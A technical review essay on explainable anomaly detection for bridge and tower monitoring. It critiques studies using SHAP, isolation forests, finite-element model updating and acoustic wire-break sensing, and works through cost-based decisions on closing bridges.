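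A faulty sensor is easier to confirm than damage, because an engineer can test or replace the sensor. *A semi-supervised interpretable machine learning framework for sensor fault detection* (Martakis, Movsessian and colleagues, 2022) combined Shapley values with a support vector machine, which can learn a boundary around normal data. The organisers of an international competition supplied the data, which were acceleration and cable-force measurements from two real cable-stayed bridges.

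They report good predictive performance on both kinds of measurement. They use "decision trajectories", a term borrowed from cognitive science, to show how individual features drive a prediction. The detector is meant to screen the sensors before any further analysis. This order is sensible because smearing from one bad channel could distort a later explanation of the structure's condition.

An explanation based on signal features may not show whether the sensor or the structure has changed. For example, if the leading feature is a slow downward trend in one cable's measured force, the cable may be losing tension or the sensor may be drifting. If the cable is losing tension, nearby cables should take up some of the load, whereas a drifting sensor would leave their readings unchanged. The engineer therefore needs to compare several cables, even if the attribution correctly identifies the one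 that caused the alarm.

### A simulated footbridge and other known causes

Simulations let researchers check an explanation against damage whose position and size are known exactly. In *An explainable artificial intelligence approach for damage detection in structural health monitoring* (2021), Peralta Abadia, Fritz and colleagues simulated a pedestrian bridge with and without damage. They detected the damage with a one-class support vector machine, which learns from a single class of data, and used SHAP to explain which features of the bridge's response indicated it.

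Their result shows that the two methods can work together. An analyst could test whether such an explanation describes the damage by moving the damage along the simulated bridge and checking whether the leading features change accordingly. Repeating the simulation without damage, but with a warmer deck or a crowd on the bridge, would show whether the same features still appear.

Work on simple beams has come closer to locating damage. Movsessian and colleagues describe a study by Onchis and Gillich that combined LIME and SHAP to characterise the position and depth of damage in cantilever beams. The study also used an index of how stable the explanations were. A cantilever is a favourable case because its fixed and free ends behave differently, so damage at one position is not confused with damage at the mirror-image position, as it can be in a symmetrical beam.

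Lim and Chi trained a model to estimate damage levels from 142,439 deck inspection records on 2,388 Korean bridges. A SHAP analysis showed that a bridge's age, daily truck traffic and vehicle weight limit were among the main influences on the estimates. Such results could help an owner decide which bridges to inspect first, but they describe differences between bridges, and a bridge's age can't explain why its vibration changed from one week to the next.

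### Satellite measurements of the Victoria Bridge

Sadeghian (2026), in *An Integrated PS-InSAR and Machine Learning Framework for Bridge Displacement Monitoring*, used satellite radar to study the Victoria Bridge in Montreal, with no sensors on the bridge itself. The bridge carries a road and a railway across the St Lawrence River. Comparing the phase of radar waves reflected from the same point on different dates reveals movements of a few millimetres towards or away from the satellite.

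The main dataset came from the European satellite Sentinel-1 and covered January 2020 to December 2024. Sadeghian summarised the movement of each reflecting point by nine features, including its average rate of movement, the size of its jumps between passes, and its displacement per degree of temperature change. An isolation forest then scored the points. This detector divides the data by random cuts and gives high scores to points that only a few cuts separate from the rest:

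s = 2^(−h/c),  c = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n

Here h is the average number of cuts needed to isolate a point, n is the number of points given to each tree, and H(n − 1) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1). Sadeghian used 256 points per tree, so c is about 10.2. A point isolated after an average of 10.2 cuts scores 0.5, and one isolated after an average of 5 cuts scores about 0.71.

The isolation forest compares each point on the bridge with other points over the same five years, whereas the detectors on the Z24 and the turbine blade compared new data with an earlier healthy period. A point it flags may therefore have behaved unusually since the bridge opened, and a change that affected every point equally would not stand out.

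Because an isolation forest consists of decision trees, SHAP can explain its scores without a surrogate. At one flagged point, jumps between passes and overall scatter contributed heavily to the score, and a plot of the point's displacement was indeed erratic. At another, the heavy contributors were skewness (how lopsided a distribution is) and kurtosis (how prone it is to extreme values), and the plot showed occasional large excursions.

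Sadeghian takes this agreement as evidence that the detector responds to physically meaningful signals. But some agreement is inevitable, because the features are calculated from the same displacements that appear in the plots. The agreement confirms that the explanation describes the measurements correctly, but it doesn't show that the bridge caused the unusual pattern.

Explanations also differed between morning and evening. Long-term trends mattered more in data from passes at about 7 a.m., and short-term fluctuations mattered more at about 7 p.m. Sadeghian attributes this mainly to less stable temperatures and atmospheric conditions in the evening, as well as the different viewing directions. If that is right, some of the explanations reflect measurement conditions rather than the structure.

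### An explanation that the numbers do not support

The thesis gives the SHAP values for one flagged point in data from a Canadian satellite mission, the RADARSAT Constellation. Negative values push the score towards an anomaly:

| Feature | SHAP value |
|---|---|
| Typical size of displacement (absolute median) | −3.35 |
| Average rate of movement | −1.42 |
| Displacement per degree of temperature change | +0.13 |
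| Each of the other six features | −0.13 to +0.12 |

The temperature feature accounts for only about 2% of the total size of the contributions, and it points towards normal behaviour. Sadeghian nevertheless calls it a notable contributor and concludes that temperature strongly influenced the point's movement. The typical size of the point's displacement was by far the largest contributor, although Sadeghian also writes that the point did not stand out for extreme displacements.

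As Sadeghian suggests, the point may well lie near the free end of a span, where thermal movement is greatest. But the SHAP values don't show this, since they would also fit an error in processing the radar signal. Sentinel-1's wavelength is 5.6 cm, and miscounting one full wave changes the apparent displacement by half that, 28 mm, because the signal travels to the bridge and back.

Inspection records could help decide between these causes, but Sadeghian had no independent assessments of the bridge's condition. He therefore treated the flagged points as statistical deviations rather than signs of danger, and noted that their movements were consistent with normal thermal behaviour.

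As a partial substitute, Sadeghian compared results from three satellite systems. Sadeghian divided the bridge into 12 zones and counted how many of the seven zones with the highest anomaly density two datasets had in common. Several pairs of datasets shared between 43% and 86% of these zones. Two random choices of seven zones out of 12 would share 58% on average, so the lower values are no better than chance.

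One pair of datasets matched perfectly, but both came from Sentinel-1 passes in the same direction. Correlations between the full rankings of the zones ranged from negative values to 0.74. Sadeghian reasonably advises using the satellites to identify broad regions for attention rather than to rank individual zones. Even good agreement would support only the location of the anomalies, and would not support the SHAP explanation of their cause.

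### A medieval tower with many visitors

The office building that Idé and Abe studied had unusual electricity use, not vibration. One of the most detailed recent cases involving a building's structure is the Guinigi Tower in Lucca, Italy, a 44 m masonry tower with a roof garden. *Deep learning and structural health monitoring* (Falchi, Girardi and colleagues, 2023) used measurements from August 2021 to July 2022. Each hour, software extracted the tower's first six natural frequencies from its vibration.

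The researchers trained a Temporal Fusion Transformer, a neural network for forecasting time series, on the frequencies and vibration levels together with the weather, the date and the number of tickets sold to visitors. From the previous 96 hours, it predicted a range for each frequency in the next hour, from the 1st to the 99th percentile. The basic anomaly score for frequency i was

n_i = (distance of the measured value outside the range) / (width of the range)

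If the predicted range were 1.19–1.23 Hz and the measured frequency 1.17 Hz, the measurement would be 0.02 Hz below a range 0.04 Hz wide, so the score would be 0.02/0.04 = 0.5. Falchi and colleagues scaled the six scores, gave less weight to the higher frequencies, and used the largest result as the tower's score.

On 6 February 2022, a magnitude 3.7 earthquake struck about 20 km from the tower. The detector raised an alarm for that hour, and the tower's vibration frequencies then returned to their predicted pattern. Because the earthquake caused no lasting change in vibration, it cannot be used to test whether the method would recognise earthquake damage.

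The detector raised many other alarms, which Falchi and colleagues attribute mainly to tourists. Visitors added about as much vibration energy to the tower as the earthquake did. However, the tower was open from 9:30 a.m. to 7:30 p.m., and the anomaly plot marks times including 10 p.m. on 1 February and 11 p.m. on 2 February. These marks appear to be alarms, and if they are, visitors can't account for all of them.

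A network trained without the ticket data still detected the earthquake and predicted narrower ranges, which suggests that visitor numbers had little influence on the frequency predictions. Tourists could still have caused the alarms, because the original network received only past ticket sales and could not account for an unusually busy hour. Comparing the alarms with attendance in the same hour would be a more direct and convincing test.

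### Simulated damage to the tower

Because the tower was undamaged, Falchi and colleagues imitated damage by lowering the measured frequencies from the hour of the earthquake onwards:

| Scenario | First frequency | Second frequency | Third to sixth frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2% | −1% | −0.5% |
| 2 | −4% | −2% | −1% |
| 3 | −4% | −4% | −4% |

The first scenario drew on changes observed in a tower in Mantua after a 2012 earthquake. The detector raised lasting alarms in all three scenarios, and the scores increased from the first to the third.

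The individual frequency scores, together with the signs of the deviations, could have provided a simple explanation without any SHAP calculation. They show which frequencies left their predicted ranges and whether they rose or fell. An engineer might use them to tell the uneven changes in scenario 2 from the uniform ones in scenario 3. Reporting only the largest score discards this information.

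The end of an alarm can be misleading too. In a variant that continually recalculated the average and spread of recent data, the alarm for scenario 3 lasted about 36 hours. By then the network had adapted to the lower frequencies and no longer flagged them. Someone who looked at the alarms a few days later could have concluded that the tower had recovered, although its frequencies were still 4% lower.

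Falchi and colleagues also examined the network's internal values and found that these followed a different path after the simulated damage. They suggest using this difference to distinguish damage from temporary overcrowding, but leave that to further work. In a later article on the method, Girardi, Gurioli and Messina still describe classifying anomalies automatically as a future aim.

Other recent work on historic buildings addresses environmental effects. Rai, Ierimonti and colleagues (2026), in *A multivariate autoencoder-based anomaly detection for post-earthquake diagnosis of masonry structures*, trained an autoencoder on vibration spectra and air temperature and used a threshold that adjusts to shifts in reconstruction error. Parola, Dirrhami and colleagues, in *Effects of Environmental Conditions on Historic Buildings*, compared interpretable models with more accurate ones for the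 Leaning Tower of Pisa.

### How the studies compare

The shortage of field checks extends beyond these cases. *Shedding Light on Explainable AI* (2026), a systematic review of explainable AI for transport infrastructure, reports analysing 163 studies published between 2015 and March 2025. It found limited testing of robustness under field conditions and no standard measures of interpretability. Studies rarely tested explanations on noisy or incomplete data, although both are common in practice. The review's selection counts are inconsistent, since excluding 174 of 301 full texts would leave 127 studies, not 163. That casts doubt on its exact totals, but its observation about field testing fits the studies compared here:

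| Study | Structure and data | Change | Check of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movsessian and colleagues | Simulated row of six masses | Simulated cold and loss of stiffness | Matched the known cold spells; did not locate the damage |
| Movsessian and colleagues | Blade of a working turbine, accelerometers | Real damage, deliberately imposed | Matched two cold periods; one false alarm unexplained |
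| Martakis and colleagues | Two cable-stayed bridges, acceleration and cable force | Sensor faults | Demonstration on competition data |
| Peralta Abadia and colleagues | Simulated footbridge | Simulated damage | Demonstration with known damage |
| Sadeghian | Victoria Bridge, satellite displacement | No known damage | No field check |
| Falchi and colleagues | Guinigi Tower, vibration sensors | Real earthquake without lasting change; simulated damage | Earthquake time known; visitors inferred as the cause of other alarms |

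## Can a detector be built so that its alarms have physical meaning?

A detector's alarms can have physical meaning if its designers know in advance what kind of change to look for. An alarm can then come with a frequency in hertz, a position on the deck, a percentage loss of stiffness or the sound of a steel wire breaking, so nobody has to interpret an anomaly score afterwards. The usual drawback is that the detector misses or misidentifies changes its designers did not foresee.

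### Alarms on named quantities

The simplest design gives each physical quantity its own limits. For a natural frequency f_i, an engineer fits the healthy relation with temperature T, as Peeters and De Roeck did on the Z24 bridge, and computes

z_i = (f_i − f̂_i(T)) / σ_i

where f̂_i(T) is the frequency expected at that temperature and σ_i is the typical error on healthy days. The alarm then shows, for example, that the first bending frequency is 0.12 Hz too low for the weather, which another team can check with its own accelerometers.

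Mode shapes and strain ratios work the same way. If two strain gauges record the same passing truck, dividing one peak by the other cancels the truck's weight. A lasting change in the ratio suggests the load now takes a different path through the structure, or that a gauge has failed.

Separate limits reduce sensitivity somewhat. The KW51 bridge has 14 tracked frequencies. If each had a false-alarm rate of 1% and they varied independently, about 13% of healthy records would set off at least one alarm. To bring the total back to 1%, the engineer would have to widen each limit from 2.6 to 3.4 standard deviations. Separate limits also miss a change in the relation between two frequencies, unless the engineer adds their difference as another named quantity.

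A more serious problem is that the chosen quantity may not respond to the damage. *Detection of wire breaks in prestressed concrete bridges by Acoustic Emission analysis* (Pirskawetz and Schmidt, 2023) describes a full-scale test on a condemned road bridge in Brandenburg, Germany. Each of its ten box girders contained 392 prestressing wires, which hold the concrete in compression. Researchers sawed through wires in two girders while cameras measured the cracks in the concrete nearby. On the girder that had been in better condition, cracks appeared at the surface only after about 125 wires had broken. From then on, the combined width of the cracks grew almost in proportion to the number of broken wires. An alarm on crack width would therefore have had an obvious meaning, but it would have come only after almost a third of the girder's wires had broken.

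A deflection limit would probably have given no useful warning before part of the Carola Bridge in Dresden collapsed on the night of 11 September 2024, injuring nobody. According to a statement by the city's public prosecutor (Staatsanwaltschaft Dresden, *Einsturz der Carolabrücke in Dresden*, 2026), an expert report found that very fine cracks were the only possible advance sign that the steel was failing. The bridge's deformation differed little from that of an undamaged structure.

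### Alarms with a location

Another design gives each sensor its own score. Several research groups have trained a separate autoencoder for every accelerometer. A faulty channel then can't distort the scores of the others, but no network can detect that two sensors have stopped moving together. *Sparse Auto-Encoder Networks to Detect and Localize Structural Changes in Metallic Bridges* (Pirrò and Gentile, 2026) trains one network on all the sensors and sets a separate threshold for each sensor's reconstruction error. This network uses the relations between sensors, but a fault in one channel may raise the errors of others, an effect called smearing.

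The first case was the Old ADA Bridge in Japan, a 59 m steel truss. Before its demolition in 2012, experimenters cut halfway through a vertical member at midspan, then all the way through, then repaired it and cut a second member. Eight accelerometers recorded the bridge's vibrations each time a test car crossed.

Each sensor's score flagged at least 31 of the 32 recordings made with damage and none of those from the intact bridge. But the published percentages imply only seven intact test recordings, and Pirrò and Gentile had already used these to choose the network's settings. Even with no false alarms in seven independent recordings, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 35%. If the repaired bridge counts as healthy, the measured rate was between 5.9% and 35.3%, depending on the sensor. Some of those alarms may have been correct, because the repair may not have fully restored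 the bridge.

The average errors show how well the method located the cuts:

| Sensor | Intact | Half cut near A3 | Full cut near A3 | Full cut near A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 0.014 | 0.045 | 0.097 | 0.087 |
| A3 | 0.014 | 0.044 | 0.123 | 0.086 |
| A4 | 0.016 | 0.046 | 0.099 | 0.119 |
| A7 | 0.009 | 0.032 | 0.080 | 0.083 |

For both full cuts, the sensor nearest the damage had the largest error of the eight. For the half cut, sensors A2, A3 and A4 had nearly equal errors. These results only narrow the damage to a stretch of the bridge, although Pirrò and Gentile count them as a precise location.

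The answer also depends on how an engineer compares the sensors. After the second member was gone, the error at A7 was about nine times its healthy value, and the error at A4 was about seven times its healthy value. An engineer who ranked the sensors by this ratio would send an inspector to A7, while ranking them by the error itself identifies the right location. An owner who didn't already know where the damage was would have no obvious reason to prefer one ranking over the other.

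The second case was the San Michele Bridge, an iron arch from 1889 that corroded while sensors were monitoring it. Errors exceeded the threshold in up to half of the test recordings and were largest at the two sensors nearest the top of the arch. Earlier work based on frequencies and mode shapes had found changes in the same region. Training took 20 to 50 minutes, whereas extracting natural frequencies from the same recordings took 5 to 41 hours. Sensor-wise detectors can locate a change only as finely as the sensor spacing allows, and they don't identify its cause. A large error near the top of the arch, for example, doesn't show whether a member has corroded or a bearing has stuck.

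### Fitting a physical model

A finite-element model can supply the mechanism. It divides a structure into many small pieces with specified shape, stiffness and mass, and calculates how the whole should vibrate. In model updating, engineers adjust the uncertain values until the calculated vibration matches the measurements. They look for the values θ that minimise an objective such as

J(θ) = Σ_r w_r [ (f_r(θ) − f_r) / f_r ]² + Σ_r u_r [ 1 − MAC_r(θ) ] + λ Σ_j [ (θ_j − θ_j⁰) / s_j ]²

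Here θ_j multiplies the stiffness of part j, f_r is a measured frequency and f_r(θ) is the calculated one. The weights w_r and u_r set how much each mode counts. MAC, the modal assurance criterion, measures how similar two mode shapes φ and φ̂ are:

MAC = (φᵀφ̂)² / [ (φᵀφ)(φ̂ᵀφ̂) ]

It is 1 when the shapes match and 0 when they have nothing in common. The last sum in J is the regularisation, which penalises departures from the starting values θ_j⁰, and s_j sets how large a change in part j is plausible.

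One common way to adjust the stiffnesses, using frequencies alone, goes as follows:

1. Calculate the frequencies with the current stiffnesses and list their relative differences r from the measured ones.
2. Change each stiffness slightly and record how much each frequency moves, which gives a table of sensitivities S.
3. Starting from θ⁰, change the stiffnesses by Δθ = (SᵀWS + λD)⁻¹ SᵀW r, where W holds the weights and D holds the values 1/s_j².
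4. Recalculate and repeat, measuring the penalty from θ⁰ each time, until the values settle.

If there are more unknown stiffnesses than measured frequencies, SᵀWS has no inverse. Without the λ term, step 3 then has no unique answer. Suppose a beam's two halves contribute equally to its only measured frequency, which has fallen by 2%. Any two stiffness changes that add up to −8% fit the measurement:

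| Assumption | Left half | Right half |
|---|---|---|
| Only the left half can change | −8% | 0 |
| Both halves are equally likely to change (s = 4% for each) | −4% | −4% |
| The left half is likelier to change (s = 4% and 2%) | −6.4% | −1.6% |

The measurement gives only the total, so where the damage appears depends on the assumption. Relying on that assumption is reasonable if it comes from an inspection, but risky if an analyst chose it to keep the calculation stable.

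*Model-Based Transfer Learning for Real-Time Damage Assessment of Bridge Networks* (Tomassini, García-Macías and Ubertini, 2025) shows how much work it can take to fit a model to a real bridge. The researchers' model of the Volumni Bridge in Perugia, Italy, had 52 uncertain values, which they cut to 46 and adjusted to match 16 measured vibration modes. To limit the ambiguity, they fitted the values that govern bending first, then those that govern twisting, and finally all 46 together. Even then, some calculated frequencies differed from the measured ones by almost 5%.

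One study tested damage identification on the Méndez-Núñez Bridge in Granada, Spain, with a week of real hourly data from October 2023. The bridge was undamaged, so the researchers calculated how four kinds of damage would change its frequencies and mode shapes, and altered the measurements accordingly. The largest fall in any frequency was between 1.6% and 4.75%, depending on the damage. A Bayesian method then estimated the stiffness of 20 deck regions, with a range of plausible values for each. The method used a neural network that approximates the finite-element model, and each hourly estimate took about three and a half minutes.

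With frequencies alone, the estimated stiffness changed in the damaged regions but also in their undamaged mirror images. Adding mode shapes reduced this ambiguity, and the largest changes were then in the damaged regions. A 15% stiffness loss in two neighbouring regions at midspan still produced only a modest response, which Tomassini and colleagues attribute to symmetry. Their starting assumptions may also have contributed, because they gave one of these regions a standard deviation of 4% and the other 2%, which put the true loss almost 4 standard deviations from the expected value in the first and 7.5 in the second.

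The test was also easier than a real case, because the simulated damage came from the same finite-element model that the neural network imitates. That model would get some of the effects of real damage wrong. Since only deck stiffness could vary, the method would have to attribute the effects of a failed bearing to the deck.

### Combining physics with learning

A hybrid detector leaves part of the prediction to a physical model and learns the rest from data:

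ŷ = m(x, θ) + g(x)

The term m is the physical model, and g is a correction learned from healthy records. On a bridge like the Z24, m could calculate the frequencies from stiffness and mass, while g accounted for the effect of frozen asphalt. The parameters θ keep their physical meaning, which g lacks. Engineers need to stop updating g once the baseline period ends, or it may learn to treat the effects of slow damage as normal.

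A physical model can instead generate the examples of damage that real bridges rarely provide. *Roadmap* (Laflamme, Blasch and Ubertini, 2026), a survey of artificial intelligence in structural monitoring, describes the shortage of labelled data as probably the most important obstacle and proposes detailed simulations as a remedy. It also reports that very few such systems are in use.

In *Damage identification for bridges using machine learning*, Qiu, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) tried this on the KW51 bridge. They divided its arch into nine parts and simulated stiffness losses of 5–40% and complete breaks in each. A classifier that compares a record with its most similar training examples used 14 natural frequencies to distinguish intact from damaged states and to locate complete breaks, both with 98–100% accuracy. Networks that used vibration from passing trains did about as well on both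 tasks.

The detection figures probably don't measure how well the method detects damage. Every "damaged" example came from the simulation, while 279 of the 280 "intact" examples in the noisier frequency test came from the real bridge. The two sources differ even without damage. The arch's third sideways frequency is 2.02 Hz in the model but 2.53 Hz on the bridge. Adding 7% to the simulated value gives 2.16 Hz, and subtracting the largest measured deviation of 6.7% from the real one gives 2.36 Hz, so the two groups still don't overlap. A classifier could therefore score almost perfectly just by telling simulations from measurements.

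The location results avoid this shortcut, because all the broken arches were simulated. They show that the classifier can recover the damage the researchers put into the model. Two further tests would need no new damage. One would check whether the classifier labels simulated recordings of the intact bridge as intact. The other would use measurements from before the 2019 repair to show how the method handles a real difference. That difference was in the connections of the diagonals, and the classifier can only choose among nine parts of the arch, so any location it gave would be wrong.

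### Listening for breaking wires

Some sensors respond to events that have one main interpretation. When a prestressing wire snaps, part of its stored energy travels through the concrete as a sound wave, which sensors on the surface can pick up. Traffic and cracking concrete also make noise, but it rarely reaches several distant sensors with as much energy. *Acoustic Emission analysis of a comprehensive database of wire breaks* (2022) found that amplitude, energy and average signal strength best distinguish wire breaks from noise.

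The arrival times give the location. If two sensors on a girder are a distance L apart, the wave travels at speed c and the second sensor receives it Δt later, the break lies at a distance

x = ½ (L − c·Δt)

from the first sensor. With sensors 10 m apart, a speed of 3,500 m/s and a delay of one millisecond, x is 3.25 m. The timing also removes noise, because a sound needs only about three milliseconds to travel the whole 10 m. Two signals further apart than that must have different sources.

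On the Brandenburg bridge, Pirskawetz and Schmidt report 111 spontaneous wire breaks between June 2020 and May 2021, detected and located by sound. The bridge was already closed, so traffic did not cause them. Many happened when a sunny day followed a cold night, and they were concentrated in particular parts of some girders. No one counted these breaks independently, so the figure doesn't give a detection rate. In the sawing test, however, the sensors registered the wires one by one from the first cut, long before the surface cracked at about the 125th wire. In trials with hammer blows, most position errors were below 50 cm where the sensors were close together.

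Nobody had planned or ordered acoustic monitoring for the Carola Bridge before it collapsed. The City of Dresden's summary of the expert report (2025) attributes the collapse to hydrogen-induced stress corrosion, which had cracked the prestressing steel, probably since construction. After the collapse, engineers installed acoustic sensors on the two parts still standing. This monitoring allowed ships to pass underneath at times, although calculations could not show that the structure met the required level of safety (Ritter, Zeidler and colleagues, 2026). The Maritime Executive's *Slowly Collapsing Bridge Disrupts River Navigation in Dresden* reports that shipping stopped temporarily after another break in the steel. The detected breaks also contributed to the decision to demolish both parts.

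Steffen Marx, who led the investigation, called acoustic measurement the only way to detect and assess this kind of damage, according to TU Dresden (2024). His claim holds best for breaks as they happen, because acoustic sensors miss every wire that broke before they were installed. A year without alarms could therefore mean that the wires are sound or that many had already failed. For earlier breaks, Pirskawetz and Schmidt point to magnetic and electrochemical inspection. Acoustic measurement also does not detect a sinking pier.

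It also needs a lot of equipment. German installations use 12 to 248 channels, and Pirskawetz (2025) explains that engineers must first measure noise, wave speed and how quickly sound fades in each structure to decide how far apart the sensors can be. Its use is spreading nonetheless. *Mehr Sicherheit für Bad Schandau* (2025), an announcement by Saxony's road authority, LASuV, describes a system for a road bridge over a railway, with installation starting in November 2025.

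### Interpretable models or explained black boxes?

Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) makes the best-known case for building meaning into a model from the start. It argues that a separate explanation cannot be completely faithful to a black box, because a completely faithful explanation could replace the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user can't tell when.

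Rudin also disputes that accuracy requires a black box when the data consist of meaningful features. For example, a short list of rules based on age, sex and criminal record predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. More generally, Rudin argues that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple enough to follow.

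The argument about faithfulness applies directly to surrogates. Even at 80 mm of settlement, Yusuf's surrogate for the Z24 detector left about a fifth of the variation in the score unexplained. The argument applies less to an exact division of the Mahalanobis distance or the PCA error, where the shares come from the score's own formula. The argument about accuracy is harder to transfer, because Rudin's examples have known outcomes for comparing models, and the owner of a working bridge usually has none.

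The main reply is that a readable model can give a precise but wrong answer. Engineers who fit a model in which only stiffness can change would mistake the added mass in the earlier two-frequency example for a 4% loss of stiffness. If the frequencies are accurate to 0.1%, the estimated loss would be 4.0 ± 0.2%, even though the stiffness hasn't changed. This result would suggest the wrong repair, whereas an anomaly score alone would not. Bayesian updating doesn't remove the problem, because its ranges cover only the possibilities the model includes.

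But a specific claim is easier to refute than a score, and a static load test with a truck would expose this mistake. Engineers should therefore always check a physical model against at least one measurement not used to fit it.

### Does physical meaning cost accuracy?

It doesn't have to. Linear detectors have matched or beaten deep networks on KW51 and the Z24, which weakens the case for deep networks, although a linear model with 810 components is hardly readable either. A more direct test comes from machinery. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis*, trained networks to classify faults in ball and roller bearings and also to predict the rate at which the defect causes impacts. Theory gives this rate. For a defect on the outer ring it is

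f = (n/2) · f_s · (1 − (d/D) cos α)

where n is the number of balls, f_s the shaft's speed in turns per second, d the ball diameter, D the diameter of the circle on which the balls run and α the contact angle.

Across three public datasets and four network designs, the extra output caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. A large gap between the predicted and theoretical rates helped identify wrong classifications, with an AUROC of 0.970 on one dataset and 0.871 on another. The network's ordinary confidence score did better, at 0.983 and 0.969, but the gap still distinguished right from wrong among classifications made with high confidence. Bridges have no comparable formula for damage. The nearest substitute is a finite-element prediction, which can be off by several percent even for an undamaged structure.

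Laflamme and colleagues describe data-driven methods as fast but not very informative, and physics-driven methods as slower but able to give a fuller assessment. The bridge studies suggest that the range of faults a method can detect matters as much as the time it takes. In Brandenburg, the alarm with the clearest meaning was also the earliest, but it detected only one damage mechanism, and the bridge's steel was already known to be prone to it. An owner with that knowledge has good reason to install acoustic sensors. A general anomaly detector is still worth running alongside them because it may respond to problems nobody thought to model, such as a settling pier or a seized bearing.

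## What does an engineer need from an alarm?

An owner who runs acoustic sensors alongside a general anomaly detector still has to decide what to do when one of them raises an alarm. The possible actions need different information:

| Action | What the engineer needs to know |
|---|---|
| Check a sensor | Which channel raised the score |
| Wait for more data | That a harmless cause is likely and any damage would grow slowly |
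| Inspect one place | The location |
| Restrict heavy vehicles | That damage is likely enough and traffic would make it worse |
| Close the structure | That the expected loss from a failure exceeds the cost of closing |
| Repair | The location and the mechanism |

Closing a bridge is the most drastic of these actions, but engineers can do it with little explanation of the alarm, because closure protects road users whichever part is failing. A repair requires the most explanation, because new concrete under the wrong bearing would not fix the fault.

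### When an explanation changes the decision

An example with invented figures shows when an explanation is worth having. Suppose that one in ten alarms on a road bridge comes from serious damage, and that closing the bridge for a week to examine it costs €200,000. If a damaged bridge stays open that week, it has a 5% chance of a collapse that would cost €100 million, so the expected loss is €5 million.

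Without an explanation, keeping the bridge open after an alarm costs €500,000 on average (a 10% chance of losing €5 million), while closing it costs €200,000, so the engineer should close it. Closing is cheaper whenever the probability of damage is above 4% (€200,000 / €5 million).

Now suppose that an explanation attributes each alarm to either the weather or the structure. It attributes 80% of harmless alarms to the weather, but also 10% of those caused by damage. Out of 1,000 alarms:

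| Explanation | Harmless | Damage | Probability of damage | Cheaper action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 720 | 10 | 1.4% | Keep open |
| Structure | 180 | 90 | 33% | Close |

The average cost per alarm falls from €200,000 to €104,000, because the engineer now keeps the bridge open after most harmless alarms.

If the explanation were "weather" for 40% of the alarms caused by damage, the probability of damage after that explanation would be 5.3%. The engineer should then close the bridge whatever the explanation, so the explanation would be worthless. An engineer who trusted a "weather" explanation and kept the bridge open would face an average cost of €248,000, more than with no explanation.

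With these costs, even the better explanation changes the engineer's decision only if between about 1% and 25% of alarms come from damage. Whatever the explanation, the engineer should keep the bridge open if the share is below that range and close it if the share is above.

An engineer can value an alarm's location in the same way. Suppose the bridge is already closed, a full search costs €40,000, and checking the named location costs €5,000. If a wrong location wastes only that visit, checking it first is worthwhile when the location is right more than one time in eight. If a wrong location also keeps the bridge closed for three more days, at about €29,000 a day, the location has to be right at least 72% of the time.

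### Where the probability of failure comes from

Li, Beck and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk*, turn this kind of comparison into a procedure that repeats as new data arrive. In simplified notation, the expected costs over one period are

keep open: q · C_F
close: C_D + q′ · (C_F − C_L)

Here q is the probability of failure with traffic and q′ without it, C_F is the full cost of a failure, C_L is the part of that cost due to lost lives, and C_D is the cost of detours and delays. The procedure also simulates future measurements, because a manager who keeps the bridge open today can still close it next week with better information.

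They applied it to the 2023 fracture on the Vänersborg railway bridge. An anomaly score doesn't provide q, so they chose a likely cause in advance, fatigue cracking, and calculated q from a model of it. In the model, a crack starts at an average depth of 1 mm, grows with each stress cycle that the strain gauges record, and becomes critical at around 15 mm.

For the opening in which the crack appeared, the procedure gave no immediate warning with a horizon of a month or less. It would have given one if Li and colleagues had weighted rebuilding costs and lost lives much more heavily relative to the disruption. At each step they also used recordings from the next five openings, which an operator could not have had at the time, and they describe the exercise as a retrospective demonstration.

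The owner, the Swedish transport administration Trafikverket, closed the bridge. The technology company CNet's *IoT News, Updates and Insights* credits a monitoring service from IoTBridge, which used strain sensors, accelerometers, an inclinometer and a weather station. According to SecurityWorldMarket's *AI upptäckte allvarlig skada på tågbro* (2023), the system informs the bridge manager only after a change has lasted for some time. This filters out brief disturbances but delays the warning when a crack spreads during a single opening, as this one did.

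### The Stavå bridge: an inspection at the wrong end

The Stavå bridge, a 100 m concrete structure designed in 1942, carried the E6, the main road between northern and southern Norway. Hagen and Andersen (2024) describe in *Asset management, condition monitoring and Digital Twins* how one of its supports failed in April 2021. Their account is detailed, but it is not independent, because Andersen worked for the bridge's owner, the Norwegian Public Roads Administration, and Hagen for SAP, which supplied the monitoring software.

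For every second of data, the software averaged the size of the acceleration at each sensor and sent an alert if the result exceeded 0.25 m/s². Alerts normally came about once a day. On 7 April they became more frequent, and by midday on 8 April they were less than 20 minutes apart. If alerts came independently at an average of one a day, three or more would fall within the same clock hour only about once in ten years.

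The engineers confirmed that the system was working properly. Sensors far apart showed the same trend, and camera images indicated that ordinary vehicles were now shaking the bridge the way only trucks had before.

On 9 April an inspector went to the northern half of the bridge, where the vibrations were largest, and found nothing. The bridge stayed open over the weekend while analysts studied individual crossings. They noticed that the strongest vibrations began within a few tenths of a second of a northbound vehicle entering at the southern end. Northbound traffic used the eastern lane, so they suspected the southeast support. On 12 April a second inspection found crushed concrete beneath the bearing there.

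Each passing wheel had been striking the unsupported end of the deck, setting off vibrations that were strongest at a sensor about 65 m away, on the supporting arch. A chart of each sensor's contribution to the alarm would have correctly ranked that sensor first, but the inspector would still have gone to the same wrong place. The order in which the vibrations reached the sensors was a better guide. A fluent written diagnosis naming the northern half would have been just as wrong, so any text a language model produces from such readings needs the same check on site.

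The inspector blocked the damaged lane with a car and stayed until traffic control was in place that evening. From then on, the owner allowed only one heavy vehicle on the bridge at a time, until a temporary replacement opened in March 2022. The owner could have imposed this restriction on 8 or 9 April, because it did not depend on knowing which bearing had failed. That is easier to see in hindsight, but the three days mattered because every heavy vehicle could add to the damage.

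### Warnings that did not lead to a decision

Earlier, in November 2018, a column of heavy vehicles, probably military, had shaken the Stavå bridge about ten times as hard as anything recorded before. An inspection then found three new cracks in the main girders. The engineers considered the event serious, and the owner added many more sensors in 2019. But the owner had little basis for deciding what acceleration was acceptable. The monitoring system reported accelerations, while structural engineers were used to judging stresses and loads.

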